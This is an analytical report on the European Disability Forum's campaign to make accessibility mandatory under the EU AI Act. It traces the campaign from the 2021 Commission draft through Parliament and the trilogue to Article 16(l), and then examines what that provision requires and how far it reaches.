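# The European Disability Forum's campaign for mandatory accessibility requirements in the EU AI Act

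## What EDF asked for, and why the 2021 draft fell short

The European Disability Forum (EDF) is an independent organisation in Brussels that brings together disability organisations from across Europe. Persons with disabilities and their families run EDF, which by its own estimate represents 100 million people. From 2021, EDF campaigned to make accessibility compulsory for AI systems under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. An accessible product is one that persons with disabilities can perceive, operate and understand, if necessary with assistive technology such as a screen reader, which reads on-screen text aloud.

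The European Commission published its draft of the Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorts AI systems by risk, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, count four levels. The highest level covers a few prohibited practices, such as some kinds of social scoring by public authorities. Companies may sell high-risk systems that meet strict requirements. These are safety components of regulated products, and systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. Limited-risk systems carry a duty to inform people, for instance that they are dealing with a machine. For everything else, the Commission and the member states would only encourage voluntary codes of conduct. Most of the duties fall on the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Some fall on the "user", an organisation that runs the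 system professionally (the final law calls it the deployer).

EDF tried to influence the draft before it came out. It answered the Commission's consultations in 2020 and met members of the cabinet of Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, according to *EDF Position on EC Artificial Intelligence proposal* (2021), an internal paper for EDF's executive committee. The Commission still left out EDF's call for accessibility. EDF therefore planned to take it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, and to the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle a final text.

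### The two accessibility directives

The EU already had two general laws on digital accessibility, and much of EDF's case turns on what they leave out.

The European Union's Web Accessibility Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/2102* (2016), applies to public sector bodies, which include the state, regional and local authorities, and other bodies governed by public law. They must make their websites and mobile apps perceivable, operable, understandable and robust (assistive technologies can interpret the content reliably). The European standard EN 301 549 provides testable criteria for these requirements. According to Eduverse's *Web Accessibility Directive (Directive (EU) 2016/2102)*, the rules have applied to all covered websites since September 2020 and to apps since June 2021. They therefore already applied in full when EDF took its position.

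Public service broadcasters are exempt, as are non-governmental organisations whose services are neither essential to the public nor meant for persons with disabilities. Live audio and video are also exempt, as is third-party content that the public body neither pays for nor controls. Member states may exempt the websites of schools and nurseries, except for essential administrative functions. A public body can also claim that compliance would be a disproportionate burden, but not on the grounds that it lacks time or knowledge or has other priorities. It has to consider its size and resources, weigh the costs against the benefit to persons with disabilities, and explain in a published accessibility statement which requirements it has not met.

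The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), the European Accessibility Act, applies to private businesses only for a closed list of products and services. The products are consumer computers and their operating systems, smartphones and similar equipment, equipment for watching television services, e-readers, and self-service terminals such as cash and ticket machines. The services are electronic communications, access to audiovisual media, parts of passenger transport, consumer banking, e-books and online shopping. The directive also covers the answering of emergency calls to 112. It places duties on manufacturers, importers, distributors and service providers through national laws. Member states did not have to apply those laws until 28 June 2025, so the duties were not yet binding in 2021.

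The European Accessibility Act's list of covered products and services does not include AI. An AI system is covered only if it is part of a listed product or service, as a chatbot in a banking app would be. The list also excludes information terminals built into vehicles, and the specialised computers inside consumer electronics do not count as consumer computers.

The exemptions are more generous to services than to products. A microenterprise, which has fewer than ten employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million, is exempt from the accessibility requirements if it provides services. If it deals in products, it must meet them and is excused mostly from paperwork. Firms of any size are exempt from a requirement to the extent that it would fundamentally alter the product or service or impose a disproportionate burden. Each firm assesses this itself using criteria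 in an annex. It must document the assessment, keep the results for five years and give them to the authorities on request, although microenterprises dealing in products need only supply the relevant facts when asked. Service providers relying on the burden exemption must renew the assessment at least every five years, and firms that have received outside money to improve accessibility cannot claim that exemption. The law firm Taylor Wessing observes in *Key EU Accessibility Act exemptions and the challenges they pose* that all but a handful of member states have given very little guidance on how to interpret these exemptions.

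### Accessibility in the draft

The European Disability Forum's *Position Paper on the European Commission Proposal for Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (November 2021) calls the lack of mandatory accessibility requirements one of the draft's weak points. In Article 69(2) and recital 81, which explains it, the Commission listed accessibility, environmental sustainability and the diversity of development teams among the things that providers of systems that are not high-risk might commit to voluntarily in a code of conduct. Drawing up a code was also optional. In recital 70, the Commission mentioned accessibility for the notices that tell people they are interacting with AI, looking at a deepfake or facing an emotion recognition system. But a recital is part of a law's preamble and creates no duty by itself, and Article 52, which creates the duty to give these notices, contained nothing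 about accessibility.

The European Commission suggested accessibility to the makers of the least risky systems but did not ask it of the makers of high-risk ones. The *Explanatory Memorandum* issued with the draft lists requirements for high-risk systems on data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security. Providers would show that they met these in a conformity assessment before sale. EDF pointed out that the annexes on this procedure did not call for any assessment of accessibility. A recruitment tool that no blind applicant could operate might have passed. EU procurement law was a partial safeguard, since it already requires public buyers to include accessibility in their specifications, except in duly justified cases. Private employers had no such obligation when they bought these systems.

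### The demands

EDF asked for "horizontal and mainstreamed accessibility requirements for AI systems irrespective of level of risk", meaning that the duty should run through the whole Act and bind everyone. It wanted the requirements to cover manuals and other information about a system, and to match existing EU law, especially the European Accessibility Act. In its position paper, EDF singled out systems that interact with people, systems under human oversight, and the interfaces through which people work with AI. It also asked that such systems be accessible to experts with disabilities who build or run them, because companies could not otherwise employ these experts on equal terms.

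EDF wanted the conformity assessment to include accessibility checks, and it wanted organisations to carry out a human rights impact assessment that covered accessibility before they put a high-risk system into use. It also backed the call of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, for independent bodies to assess high-risk systems as a rule. Under the draft, most providers of high-risk systems would have assessed their own systems, so an accessibility check within the conformity assessment would have depended on the provider's own judgement.

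In April 2022 EDF and eight other groups, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and European Digital Rights, published a joint paper on accessibility alone. The European Disability Forum's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) puts more emphasis than the earlier paper on the draft's failure to place any accessibility duty on organisations that use AI. The nine groups wanted the requirement to cover AI systems "and their use". The addition is sensible, because an employer can set up accessible software in a way that stops it working well with a screen reader.

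EDF's wider demands included bans on remote biometric identification, most emotion recognition and several uses that the draft merely classed as high-risk, such as AI that decides who gets access to education or jobs.

### Duty, coherence and danger

EDF's legal argument starts from the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD). The EU has been a party since January 2011, and all its member states have ratified it. Article 9 requires parties to take appropriate measures so that persons with disabilities have access to information and communications technologies on an equal basis with others. EDF argues that a legislature with this duty cannot make accessibility optional for companies, and that doing so "reinforces the paternalistic approach to disability". The legislature's duty is hard to dispute, since Parliament and Council had already written in the recitals of the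 European Accessibility Act that the convention is an integral part of EU law and binds the institutions.

It is less clear how much follows from the convention. According to the same recitals, the UN committee for the convention sees a need for "concrete, enforceable and time-bound benchmarks", and a voluntary code is none of these. But the committee also has gradual implementation in mind, and the phrase "appropriate measures" leaves a legislature some choice of instrument. The Commission could have replied that new accessibility duties belonged in the European Accessibility Act, whose list of products and services it can propose to extend. That would have been slow, since the first scheduled report on whether to extend the list is due only by June 2030. The convention therefore gives good grounds for saying that the EU owed persons with disabilities a binding rule on AI, but it does not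 settle whether that rule belonged in the AI Act or had to cover every system.

EDF called the voluntary approach inconsistent with the two accessibility directives and with EU laws on electronic communications, audiovisual media and equal treatment at work. This is weak as a claim of legal contradiction, because each of those laws sets requirements only within its own field. The European Accessibility Act's recitals state that its requirements do not bind products and services outside its scope, and that it should not change whether accessibility provisions in other EU laws are compulsory or voluntary. A voluntary clause in the AI Act fitted poorly with the direction of EU policy, but it broke no rule in either directive.

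The other part is practical, and better. Annex I of the European Accessibility Act sets out in detail what an accessible product or service has to offer. Under Article 24(2), if a later EU law requires a product to be accessible without specifying what this involves, a product that meets the matching requirements of Annex I is presumed to meet that law too, for the features concerned, unless that law provides otherwise. Under Article 25, compliance with the technical standards adopted for the Act can serve the same purpose. The legislators would not have had to invent an accessibility test for AI, and developers would have known in advance how to comply. In the joint paper, EDF and its partners list laws and proposals that already refer to the Act, including the 2021 regulation on rail passengers' rights and two proposals that the Commission itself made in 2021, on a European digital identity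 and on infrastructure for alternative fuels. The lack of such a reference in the AI draft is therefore hard to attribute to technical obstacles.

Article 24 sets out how a company can fulfil an accessibility obligation that another law has imposed. It cannot create that obligation, and the Commission's draft did not impose one.

Annex I is also limited in what it can do for AI, because it deals mostly with interfaces and information. The joint paper's remark that its requirements "can be easily applied to AI systems" overlooks this. Under the annex, a product that uses speech must offer an alternative to speech. Visual elements must allow for magnification and work with assistive devices, and anyone who cannot use biometric identification must have an alternative. These requirements carry over fairly easily to a chatbot or an interview platform. But a speech recogniser that fails to understand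 a person with a speech impairment could satisfy the annex by offering a keyboard, and a hiring tool could have a fully accessible interface and still mark candidates down for unusual facial expressions. EDF treated the hiring problem under discrimination, probably rightly, and an accessibility duty built on Annex I would have done little about it.

Third, EDF argued that accessibility should not depend on a system's risk level, because a system that poses little risk to most people can endanger someone who cannot operate it. Its examples were a self-driving car with controls a disabled passenger cannot use, smart-home appliances, and a malfunctioning system with inaccessible shutdown instructions.

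The car is a poor example because, according to the Commission's memorandum, cars come under older product legislation, to which the AI Act would not directly apply. The EU would only have to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it made further rules under that legislation. An accessibility clause for all risk levels would therefore not have applied to the car by itself. The Commission left such cars to other laws, but it did not regard them as harmless.

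The appliance and the shutdown instructions are stronger examples because they show a gap in the Commission's method. The Commission classified systems by their intended purpose, which stays the same for every user even when the danger differs. A blind person may not know that a display is showing a warning that a sighted person can read, and classification by purpose doesn't account for that difference. EDF documented no such accident in either paper, so the size of the problem remained a guess. The argument also supports less than EDF concluded from it. Accessible safety information and an accessible way to stop the system would address much of the danger. An inaccessible film recommender excludes people without putting anyone at risk, so the case against it has to rest on the convention and on equal access.

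### The Commission's case

The Commission had considered a law about as broad as the one EDF wanted. The policy options compared in its memorandum ranged from a voluntary labelling scheme to Option 4, which would have set mandatory requirements for all AI systems, "irrespective of the risk they pose". The Commission chose binding rules for high-risk systems only, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It justified this choice by proportionality, the principle of EU law that a measure may not go further than its aim requires. It argued that regulation should burden businesses only where a system is likely to pose high risks to fundamental rights or safety, and that wider rules would raise compliance costs and prices and slow the uptake of AI unnecessarily. Most respondents to its 2020 public consultation, which drew 1,215 contributions, also favoured a risk-based approach over blanket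 regulation.

This is a serious objection to a duty on every system. EDF gave no figures in response and proposed no relief for the smallest firms, although the European Accessibility Act, which EDF took as its model, exempts microenterprises that provide services. Under EDF's version of the AI Act, a two-person company with a free AI app would have had to meet accessibility requirements, while a company of the same size selling e-books is exempt under the Accessibility Act.

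Still, the objection applies to a broader proposal than EDF's. Option 4 would have imposed mandatory requirements on all AI, with whatever documentation and testing they involved, while EDF asked for one requirement at every risk level. The Commission's draft already applied one kind of duty outside the high-risk category, since even a low-risk chatbot would have to disclose that it is a machine. That duty applies because the chatbot interacts with people, which is also why accessibility matters. A rule limited to systems that people operate or talk to would have given EDF most of what it wanted at a lower cost than Option 4, and the disclosure duty would have been a precedent for it.

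Proportionality does not justify omitting accessibility from the requirements for high-risk systems. Providers of these systems already faced binding requirements and an assessment before sale, so accessibility would have added one item to an existing procedure. The Commission justified the items it did include as necessary to deal with risks "not covered by other existing legal frameworks". Accessibility met that test, since neither directive covered a recruitment tool sold to a private employer. The memorandum lists the integration of persons with disabilities among the rights that the proposal would promote in some domains, but gives no reason for the omission. Article 16(l) of the final law places the accessibility duty on providers of high-risk systems.

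## How the requirement entered the law: Parliament, Council and the final negotiation

### The coalition and the governments

On 30 November 2021, EDF and 114 other organisations published a joint statement addressed to the Parliament, the Council and the national governments. According to EDF's *Civil society and EDF call on the EU to put fundamental rights* (2021), the ten groups that drafted it included EDF, the network European Digital Rights, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and ANEC, which represents consumers in setting technical standards. Under one of the statement's nine headings, the signatories asked for accessibility requirements for all AI systems. The other headings included bans, public registers, legal remedies and the environment.

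The alliance brought EDF's demand to groups that were already lobbying on the Act. It also made accessibility one item on a long list, where facial recognition and predictive policing drew far more attention.

The Slovenian presidency sent the other governments a first compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the day before the coalition published its statement. Eighteen governments had commented on the first 29 articles, but the presidency had time to redraft only Articles 1 to 7 and three annexes, with a few related changes elsewhere. It left Article 16, which lists the duties of providers of high-risk systems, for later. Its summary of the main changes doesn't mention accessibility. One change conflicted with EDF's wish for a duty at every level of risk. Under that change, selling or using a general-purpose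 AI system, which can perform many different tasks, would not by itself trigger any of the Act's requirements.

Nearly a year later, on 17 October 2022, EDF and ten other organisations wrote to the EU's telecoms and digital ministers and to Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister for digitisation, whose government then held the presidency. Their letter, Amnesty International's *Ensure fundamental rights protections in the Council position on the AI Act* (2022), asked for mandatory accessibility requirements for "providers and users of all AI systems throughout the life cycle". The signatories also wanted people to be able to get an accessible explanation of decisions made with the help of AI, and wanted accessibility experts to have an equal say when standards bodies wrote the technical rules.

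At that point the Council's draft still treated accessibility as voluntary, according to the European Disability Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Act needs to protect human rights*. The governments had therefore kept the Commission's approach.

On 6 December 2022 the Council unanimously adopted its general approach, the position it would take into negotiations with Parliament. The Council had softened its position on general-purpose AI and now proposed some requirements through later implementing acts, according to EPRS's *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (2023), a briefing from Parliament's research service. But despite the letter, it added no accessibility duty for high-risk systems to Article 16. In the tables the Council later drew up for the negotiations, the column for its own position is empty on this point.

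Few records show what governments thought about accessibility. The notes that the presidency sent to the other governments in November 2021, July 2023 and November 2023 mention no debate on it. The governments may have considered a binding duty and rejected it, or they may never have discussed one.

### The grant

EDF gained an AI specialist only after the Council had settled its position, when Kave Noori joined as AI policy officer in January 2023. He joined under a project, described in the European Disability Forum's *Disability Inclusive Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, to lobby EU policymakers and teach disability organisations about AI. The European AI & Society Fund pays for the project, which runs from January 2023 to December 2027.

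In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Kave Noori and Marine Uldry from the European Disability Forum*, EDF's staff call the support a "gamechanger" for their capacity. They say that many of EDF's member organisations were only starting to work on AI, and that in many countries these organisations had little money and might be busy securing shelter and social support for their own members. Some members cared a great deal about particular issues but could not lobby on them separately. Much of the work therefore fell to EDF's Brussels office and its allies. The new officer came too late to influence the Council's general approach, but Parliament had not yet settled its position.

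### The committees in May 2023

The board of the European Disability Forum (2023) adopted a resolution on the AI Act on 1 April. It repeated unchanged the 2021 demand that AI systems meet mandatory accessibility requirements "regardless of their level of risk". The board also reminded the EU institutions that Article 4(3) of the UN disability convention obliges them to consult persons with disabilities, through their own organisations, when making AI policy.

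Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees handled the Act jointly. Each had a rapporteur, the member who leads the work on a law and negotiates its text. They were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group. Shadow rapporteurs did the same job for the other political groups. In late April the groups reached a deal on the whole text. A member of Parliament told the news site Euractiv that the groups would have to support it "without the possibility of tabling alternative amendments", as quoted in Digital Watch's *European Parliament moves closer to adoption of AI Act* (2023).

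On Monday 8 May 2023, EDF publicly appealed to the members of both committees, which were due to vote on 11 May (Agence Europe, *European Disability Forum calls on MEPs to ensure accessibility of artificial intelligence*, 2023). It asked them to make accessibility compulsory for "AI systems and products" and to refer to the European Accessibility Act. EDF omitted the phrase about all levels of risk, but it didn't limit the demand to high-risk systems either. Its president, Yannis Vardakastanis, said that inaccessible AI was leaving persons with disabilities behind.

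The account of what happened next comes from EDF. In the interview with the European AI & Society Fund, EDF staff say that "through hard work and some miracles" they convinced the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs to add mandatory accessibility for high-risk AI. They say this happened "at the last minute (about 3 days before the vote)", after many other meetings in Parliament.

The interview does not specify which vote, but it was almost certainly the committee vote of 11 May rather than the plenary vote of 14 June. The committees' report, published by the European Parliament (2023), already contains a new recital 53a, which calls on providers to build accessibility into high-risk systems. The full Parliament adopted an identical recital in June, with the same typing errors. The plenary minutes, in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), confirm that the June vote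 was on this report, which they list under the names of Benifei and Tudorache. The public appeal was made on 8 May, three days before the committee vote.

If EDF remembers the date correctly, it was still publicly appealing to the committees at about the time the negotiators gave way in private. That date would also mean that the April deal could still be changed, at least where the negotiators agreed. According to EPRS, the committees adopted the report by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions.

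### Parliament's text of 14 June

The full Parliament approved the position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023), a news item from SCL, a society of technology lawyers. Before the amendments, Article 16 did not mention accessibility. The text in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) adds point (ja), which requires providers to "ensure that the high-risk AI system complies with accessibility requirements".

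The new point does not define these requirements. Recital 53a names the Web Accessibility Directive and the European Accessibility Act, but a provider reading only the binding article would not have known which standard to meet. The recital's reasoning is also broader than the article. It starts from the UN convention, as EDF did, and calls for universal design in "all new technologies and services" so that everyone who uses AI or is affected by it has full and equal access. Only its last sentence narrows the scope to high-risk systems, so Members of Parliament accepted an argument for making all AI accessible but adopted a duty that covers only part of it.

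In the same vote, MEPs also proposed rules outside the high-risk category. A new Article 28b covered foundation models, the large models on which chatbots such as ChatGPT run. Providers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data, limit energy use, write documentation and register the model in an EU database. The article contains no accessibility requirement. Adding one would not have met EDF's whole demand, but it would have been a natural extension, since many different products rely on the same model.

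On the day of the vote, the European Disability Forum said in its response, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, that it was disappointed that no political group had tabled amendments for binding accessibility requirements across all AI systems. It repeated its warning about supposedly low-risk systems. It welcomed other parts of the text, including the transparency duties for foundation models, and asked Parliament's negotiators to secure accessibility for all systems in the final law.

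The April deal probably explains why no group tabled a wider accessibility amendment in plenary. Doing so would have broken the deal and given others a reason to reopen points of their own. The groups may also have thought the wider duty wrong or too costly. In either case, EDF's complaint confirms that the committee text already contained the high-risk limit and that no one formally tried to remove it in the five weeks before the plenary.

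### The trilogue

Parliament, the Council and the Commission opened the trilogue on the evening of the plenary vote. EDF expected difficulty with the member states, and in the interview its staff call it a challenge to get them to accept the accessibility requirement. EDF also helped draft another joint appeal to the negotiators, Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights in the EU Artificial Intelligence*.

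The requirement met very little resistance. In trilogues, officials work from a table with four columns, which set out the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position, the Council's position and the draft agreement. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) contains the 10 July version, which has a row for the new point in Article 16. The Commission's and the Council's columns are blank. Parliament's column contains its short clause, and the fourth column repeats it, adding that the system must comply "in accordance with" the European Accessibility Act and the Web Accessibility Directive, both cited by number. The row is green, meaning that the Council's presidency and Parliament had provisionally agreed it at technical level. They reached this agreement within four weeks of the plenary vote, after two technical meetings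 and some informal contacts.

The addition moved the two directives from the recital into the article, so providers could tell which requirements the article meant. The table does not show who suggested it. EDF had asked for a reference to the Accessibility Act since 2021, and Parliament's recital already cited both laws, so either side could easily have proposed the addition.

Parliament had also wanted Article 16 to oblige providers to warn the people overseeing a system about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, and to give specifications for input data. The agreed column for Article 16 contains neither requirement. The accessibility clause is unchanged in the version of 24 November, also titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023). By then the presidency had listed twelve topics for political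 decision at the fifth trilogue on 6 December, including police use of AI, foundation models and fines, but not accessibility.

The fundamental rights impact assessment, also on that list, was contested. EDF and its allies had asked for it, and Parliament had adopted it as a duty on deployers of high-risk systems, but the Council had nothing comparable. In July the presidency suggested limiting the duty to public bodies. By November the presidency was willing to include private companies that provide services of general interest, but it wanted a "light version" without Parliament's six-week consultation, in which representatives of affected groups could have taken part.

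The accessibility clause was easier to accept because it placed no new task on public authorities that use AI and relied on two directives that the governments had already approved. The presidency told the other governments that the provisions marked green fell within their general approach, although the general approach had contained no accessibility duty. The presidency apparently regarded the clause as a minor addition.

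The coalition could not be sure of this, because the negotiating tables were marked for limited distribution and civil society groups relied partly on leaks. In an update written after July, Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues*, the coalition predicted that the Act would include a limited requirement for developers of high-risk systems. It thought the full demand, a duty covering all systems, was unlikely to succeed. Neither Parliament nor the Council had proposed such a duty, so Parliament's negotiators had nothing in their mandate to support arguing for it. EDF had in practice lost that part of the campaign in May, before the trilogue began.

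The clause became Article 16(l) of the final law. In March 2024 the European Disability Forum (EDF) called the outcome a "partial win". Its *AI Act agreement* describes the duty for high-risk systems as "an important inclusion" but judges that the Act as a whole falls short of the "gold standard" that civil society had hoped for. Vardakastanis called on the EU to close the gap with future initiatives.

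### How much credit belongs to EDF

The only evidence that EDF persuaded the rapporteurs is its own account, in an interview published by its funder. Both organisations had reason to present the work as a success. In the interview, EDF names no member of Parliament and does not explain what changed the negotiators' minds. It also does not say whether it proposed limiting the requirement to high-risk systems as a fallback or whether the rapporteurs offered that limit as the most they would accept.

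The circumstances still support EDF's account. Neither the Commission nor the Council had proposed the duty. It appeared in the committees' text the week EDF was pressing for it, with a recital that follows EDF's argument from the UN convention and cites the directive EDF wanted the Act to mention. EDF also had little to gain from inventing a last-minute change of mind, since the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs could easily have contradicted it.

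EDF can reasonably be credited with a large part in getting the clause into Parliament's text, though others contributed. The groups that signed the 2022 joint paper had asked for the same thing, and some had more staff working on the Act than EDF did before 2023. Members of Parliament may also have favoured accessibility without any prompting, because the convention bound the EU regardless of lobbying. But they had had two years to act on that obligation, and by EDF's account the clause was still missing a few days before the committee vote. There is no comparable evidence that EDF influenced the Council or supplied the article's reference to the two directives.

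The effect of the grant is harder to judge. Before it paid for a policy officer, EDF had already formulated its demand, built its alliances and written to the ministers, but had won nothing binding from the Commission or the Council. It succeeded with Parliament four months after the officer started. The extra staff time probably helped, because the campaign depended on repeated meetings, but Parliament was also the institution most open to the coalition's demands, and EDF might have been heard there with fewer staff.

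## What Article 16(l) requires, of whom and from when

Article 16 of the European Union's AI Act lists twelve duties for providers of high-risk AI systems. The last, point (l), requires a provider to ensure that its system "complies with accessibility requirements in accordance with" the Web Accessibility Directive and the European Accessibility Act. Lawmakers explained their reasons in *Recital 80* of the preamble, which began as Parliament's recital 53a.

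### Providers and high-risk systems

The provider is usually the developer, but under Article 25 another company becomes a provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. An employer that adapts a general chatbot to screen job applicants therefore takes on the accessibility duty. The original developer must then help the new provider, and since the 2026 amendments this includes supplying documentation good enough to assess compliance with Article 16. The developer can avoid this duty to help by clearly specifying that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

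Deployers have no accessibility duty of their own. Under Article 26 they must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. An employer that makes accessible software unusable by setting it up badly has probably not breached the AI Act, though it may have breached equality law. Distributors don't have to check accessibility before they resell a system.

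Among the regulated products listed in Annex I, Article 16 covers high-risk AI in Section A products, such as toys and medical devices, but not in Section B products, such as cars, which have their own rules. The AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery law. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and four of its other articles, but Article 16 is not among them, so the accessibility duty no longer covers AI in machinery.

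A provider can also treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if the system performs only narrow or preparatory tasks and poses no significant risk. The provider must still register the system but has no Article 16 duties for it.

### What "by design" adds

In recital 80, lawmakers kept Parliament's argument for universal design, which it based on the UN disability convention. Universal design means design that works for as many people as possible from the start. Lawmakers called it "essential that providers ensure full compliance with accessibility requirements, including" the two directives. They also asked providers to comply "by design" and to build the necessary measures into the system "as much as possible".

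The phrase "by design" does not appear in Article 16(l). A provider that finished an inaccessible product and made it accessible just before sale would comply, even if it ignored the recital's advice to design for accessibility. That advice is sound, because late repairs tend to cost more and work less well, but an authority could hardly fine a company for ignoring it.

### Does the duty cover every high-risk system?

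The main uncertainty about Article 16(l) is whether it extends the two directives to systems they don't already cover. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act*, a law firm's note for companies, takes the narrow view that the requirements apply only where a high-risk system falls within the scope of EU accessibility law, for example in consumer electronics, self-service terminals, banking or online shopping. On this view, a recruitment tool sold to a private employer would normally have no accessibility requirements to meet.

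EDF reads Article 16(l) as covering all high-risk systems, whether or not they fall within the scope of the directives it cites. *A guide to monitor implementation in your country* (Noori, 2025) tells disability organisations that developers of high-risk systems "will need to follow the accessibility requirements of these Directives", and it makes no exception for systems outside their scope. Noori also regrets that lower-risk tools won't have to be accessible unless one of the directives covers them, a complaint that makes sense only if high-risk systems face no such condition. *Accessibility and the EU AI Act* (Swan, 2026), written for an accessibility consultancy, likewise advises that anyone who builds recruitment screening must make it accessible.

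All three state their view without arguing for it, so any argument has to come from the legislation itself. The words "in accordance with" fit both views. They could mean that a system must comply only as far as the directives require, so a product outside their scope would not have to comply at all. The European Accessibility Act gives this reading some support, because its Annex I presents the general requirements as applying to the products and services that the directive covers. But the words could equally mean that Article 16(l) makes accessibility compulsory for high-risk systems and uses the directives to define it.

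The rest of the wording favours the wide view. Article 50(5), on notices about AI, requires conformity with "the applicable accessibility requirements", but Article 16(l) omits the word "applicable". Article 16 also requires providers to keep a system's logs only "when under their control", while point (l) has no such condition and refers simply to "the high-risk AI system".

The recital supports the same reading. It aims for access for everyone who uses AI or might be affected by it, and the word "including" makes the two directives examples of accessibility requirements, not a complete list. But a recital cannot widen an article, and a company could argue that "full compliance with accessibility requirements" means complying only with existing legal requirements.

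The evidence from the negotiations is mixed. Parliament's original clause covered all high-risk systems, and nothing in the negotiating tables suggests that the negotiators added the two directives to narrow it. But the Council presidency treated the clause as part of the governments' earlier position, which is easier to understand if the governments thought they were only restating existing law.

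Article 16(l) would still have some effect on the narrow view, so redundancy is not a good reason to reject that view. Under the Web Accessibility Directive, a public body is responsible for its own website, and under the European Accessibility Act, a bank is responsible for its own app. Article 16(l) would also make the developer of the AI inside them responsible, and expose the developer to fines under the AI Act.

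The wide view leaves it unclear whether exemptions apply. The Accessibility Act exempts very small service companies from its requirements and lets any firm claim a disproportionate burden. If Article 16(l) takes its requirements from that directive, it may take the exemptions too, and a small recruitment start-up could then escape the duty even on EDF's reading. Neither the article nor the recital settles this.

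The Commission could clear up both questions, but lawmakers did not specifically tell it to. Article 96 lists the subjects on which it must issue guidelines, including Articles 8 to 15 and Article 25. The Omnibus added Article 26, on deployers, to the list, but not Article 16. In the Omnibus's recitals, lawmakers do ask the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time for all the high-risk rules, so guidance on accessibility would fit its task.

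On balance, the wide view is the better reading of the text, though it is not safe to rely on in court. A cautious company would still follow it. Hogan Lovells itself recommends that developers of high-risk systems test against recognised accessibility standards and document the results.

### Who checks before sale

Nobody has to check accessibility as such before a high-risk system goes on sale. The Act, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024, defines a conformity assessment as the process of establishing whether a system meets the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2. These are the technical requirements, on matters such as data and human oversight, while the accessibility duty is in Section 3. Section 2 does require "accessible" instructions for deployers, but that requirement does not mention persons with disabilities.

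The accessibility duty is in Article 16(l), outside Section 2, which limits what providers have to document. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the technical documentation has to demonstrate compliance only with Section 2. When an authority asks a provider to prove conformity under Article 16(k) or Article 21, the provider again has to prove compliance only with that section. A provider could therefore complete all the required paperwork without recording whether a blind person can use its product.

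Two other duties partly fill this gap. Article 17 requires a provider to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures that ensure compliance with the whole regulation. Procedures that ignored accessibility would be deficient, and whoever assesses them could object. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaches any part of the Act must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. These duties could catch a careless company, but neither requires anyone to test the product with a screen reader.

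The fundamental rights impact assessment doesn't mention accessibility either. Under Article 27, public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must carry one out before they first use most Annex III systems. (The law gives this task to deployers, not to developers as Noori's guide states.) The assessment must describe the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. A conscientious public body would consider persons with disabilities and might notice that some of them cannot operate the system. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, must produce a questionnaire for these assessments, and including a question about accessibility would achieve much of what EDF wanted without changing the law.

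### Notices and voluntary codes

Article 50(5) is the Act's only binding accessibility rule outside the high-risk category. It requires the notices that tell people about chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition to meet the applicable accessibility requirements. In 2021 the Commission had left this point to a recital. The Article 50 duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so this is the first accessibility rule in the Act to take effect.

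It covers the notice but not the system behind it. The rule may require a company to tell a blind customer in an accessible way that she is talking to a machine, but it does not require the chat window to work with her screen reader. Swan advises retailers to make both the chatbot and its label accessible. That is correct for online shops, but the duty to make the chatbot accessible comes from the European Accessibility Act. Because of the word "applicable", a company could also argue that no accessibility requirements apply to its notice.

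Only voluntary codes of conduct cover the other features of lower-risk systems. Under Article 95, the AI Office and the member states must encourage such codes, and paragraph 2(e) lists accessibility for persons with disabilities among their possible aims. The Commission proposed a similar arrangement in 2021, which EDF rejected. Noori nevertheless advises disability organisations to help draft the codes, and suggests that they approach the responsible ministry and work with consumer groups, which know product safety law. This advice is sensible as long as everyone understands that the codes are voluntary.

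### Showing compliance through EN 301 549

Neither Article 16(l) nor recital 80 contains technical criteria, so a developer needs a standard to work from. The obvious candidate is EN 301 549, which covers websites, apps, other software, documents and self-service machines. It applies to software in general, so a developer of recruitment tools can use it even though no directive has a chapter on recruitment. Noori also recommends EN 17161, a standard for organising the design process so that a product suits a wider range of users.

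A European standard is voluntary, but it gains legal weight when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A company that follows it is then presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. EN 301 549 already has this status for the Web Accessibility Directive, but only in an older version that predates the work on the European Accessibility Act.

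A new version of the standard came out in September 2026. Writing for EDF, Antonucci Rezende (2026) explained in *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out* that the Commission had requested the revision so that the standard could also serve the European Accessibility Act. The Commission still had to check the new version against both directives and cite it in the Official Journal. Until it has done both, developers can use the new version as good evidence of careful work, but it gives them no presumption of conformity.

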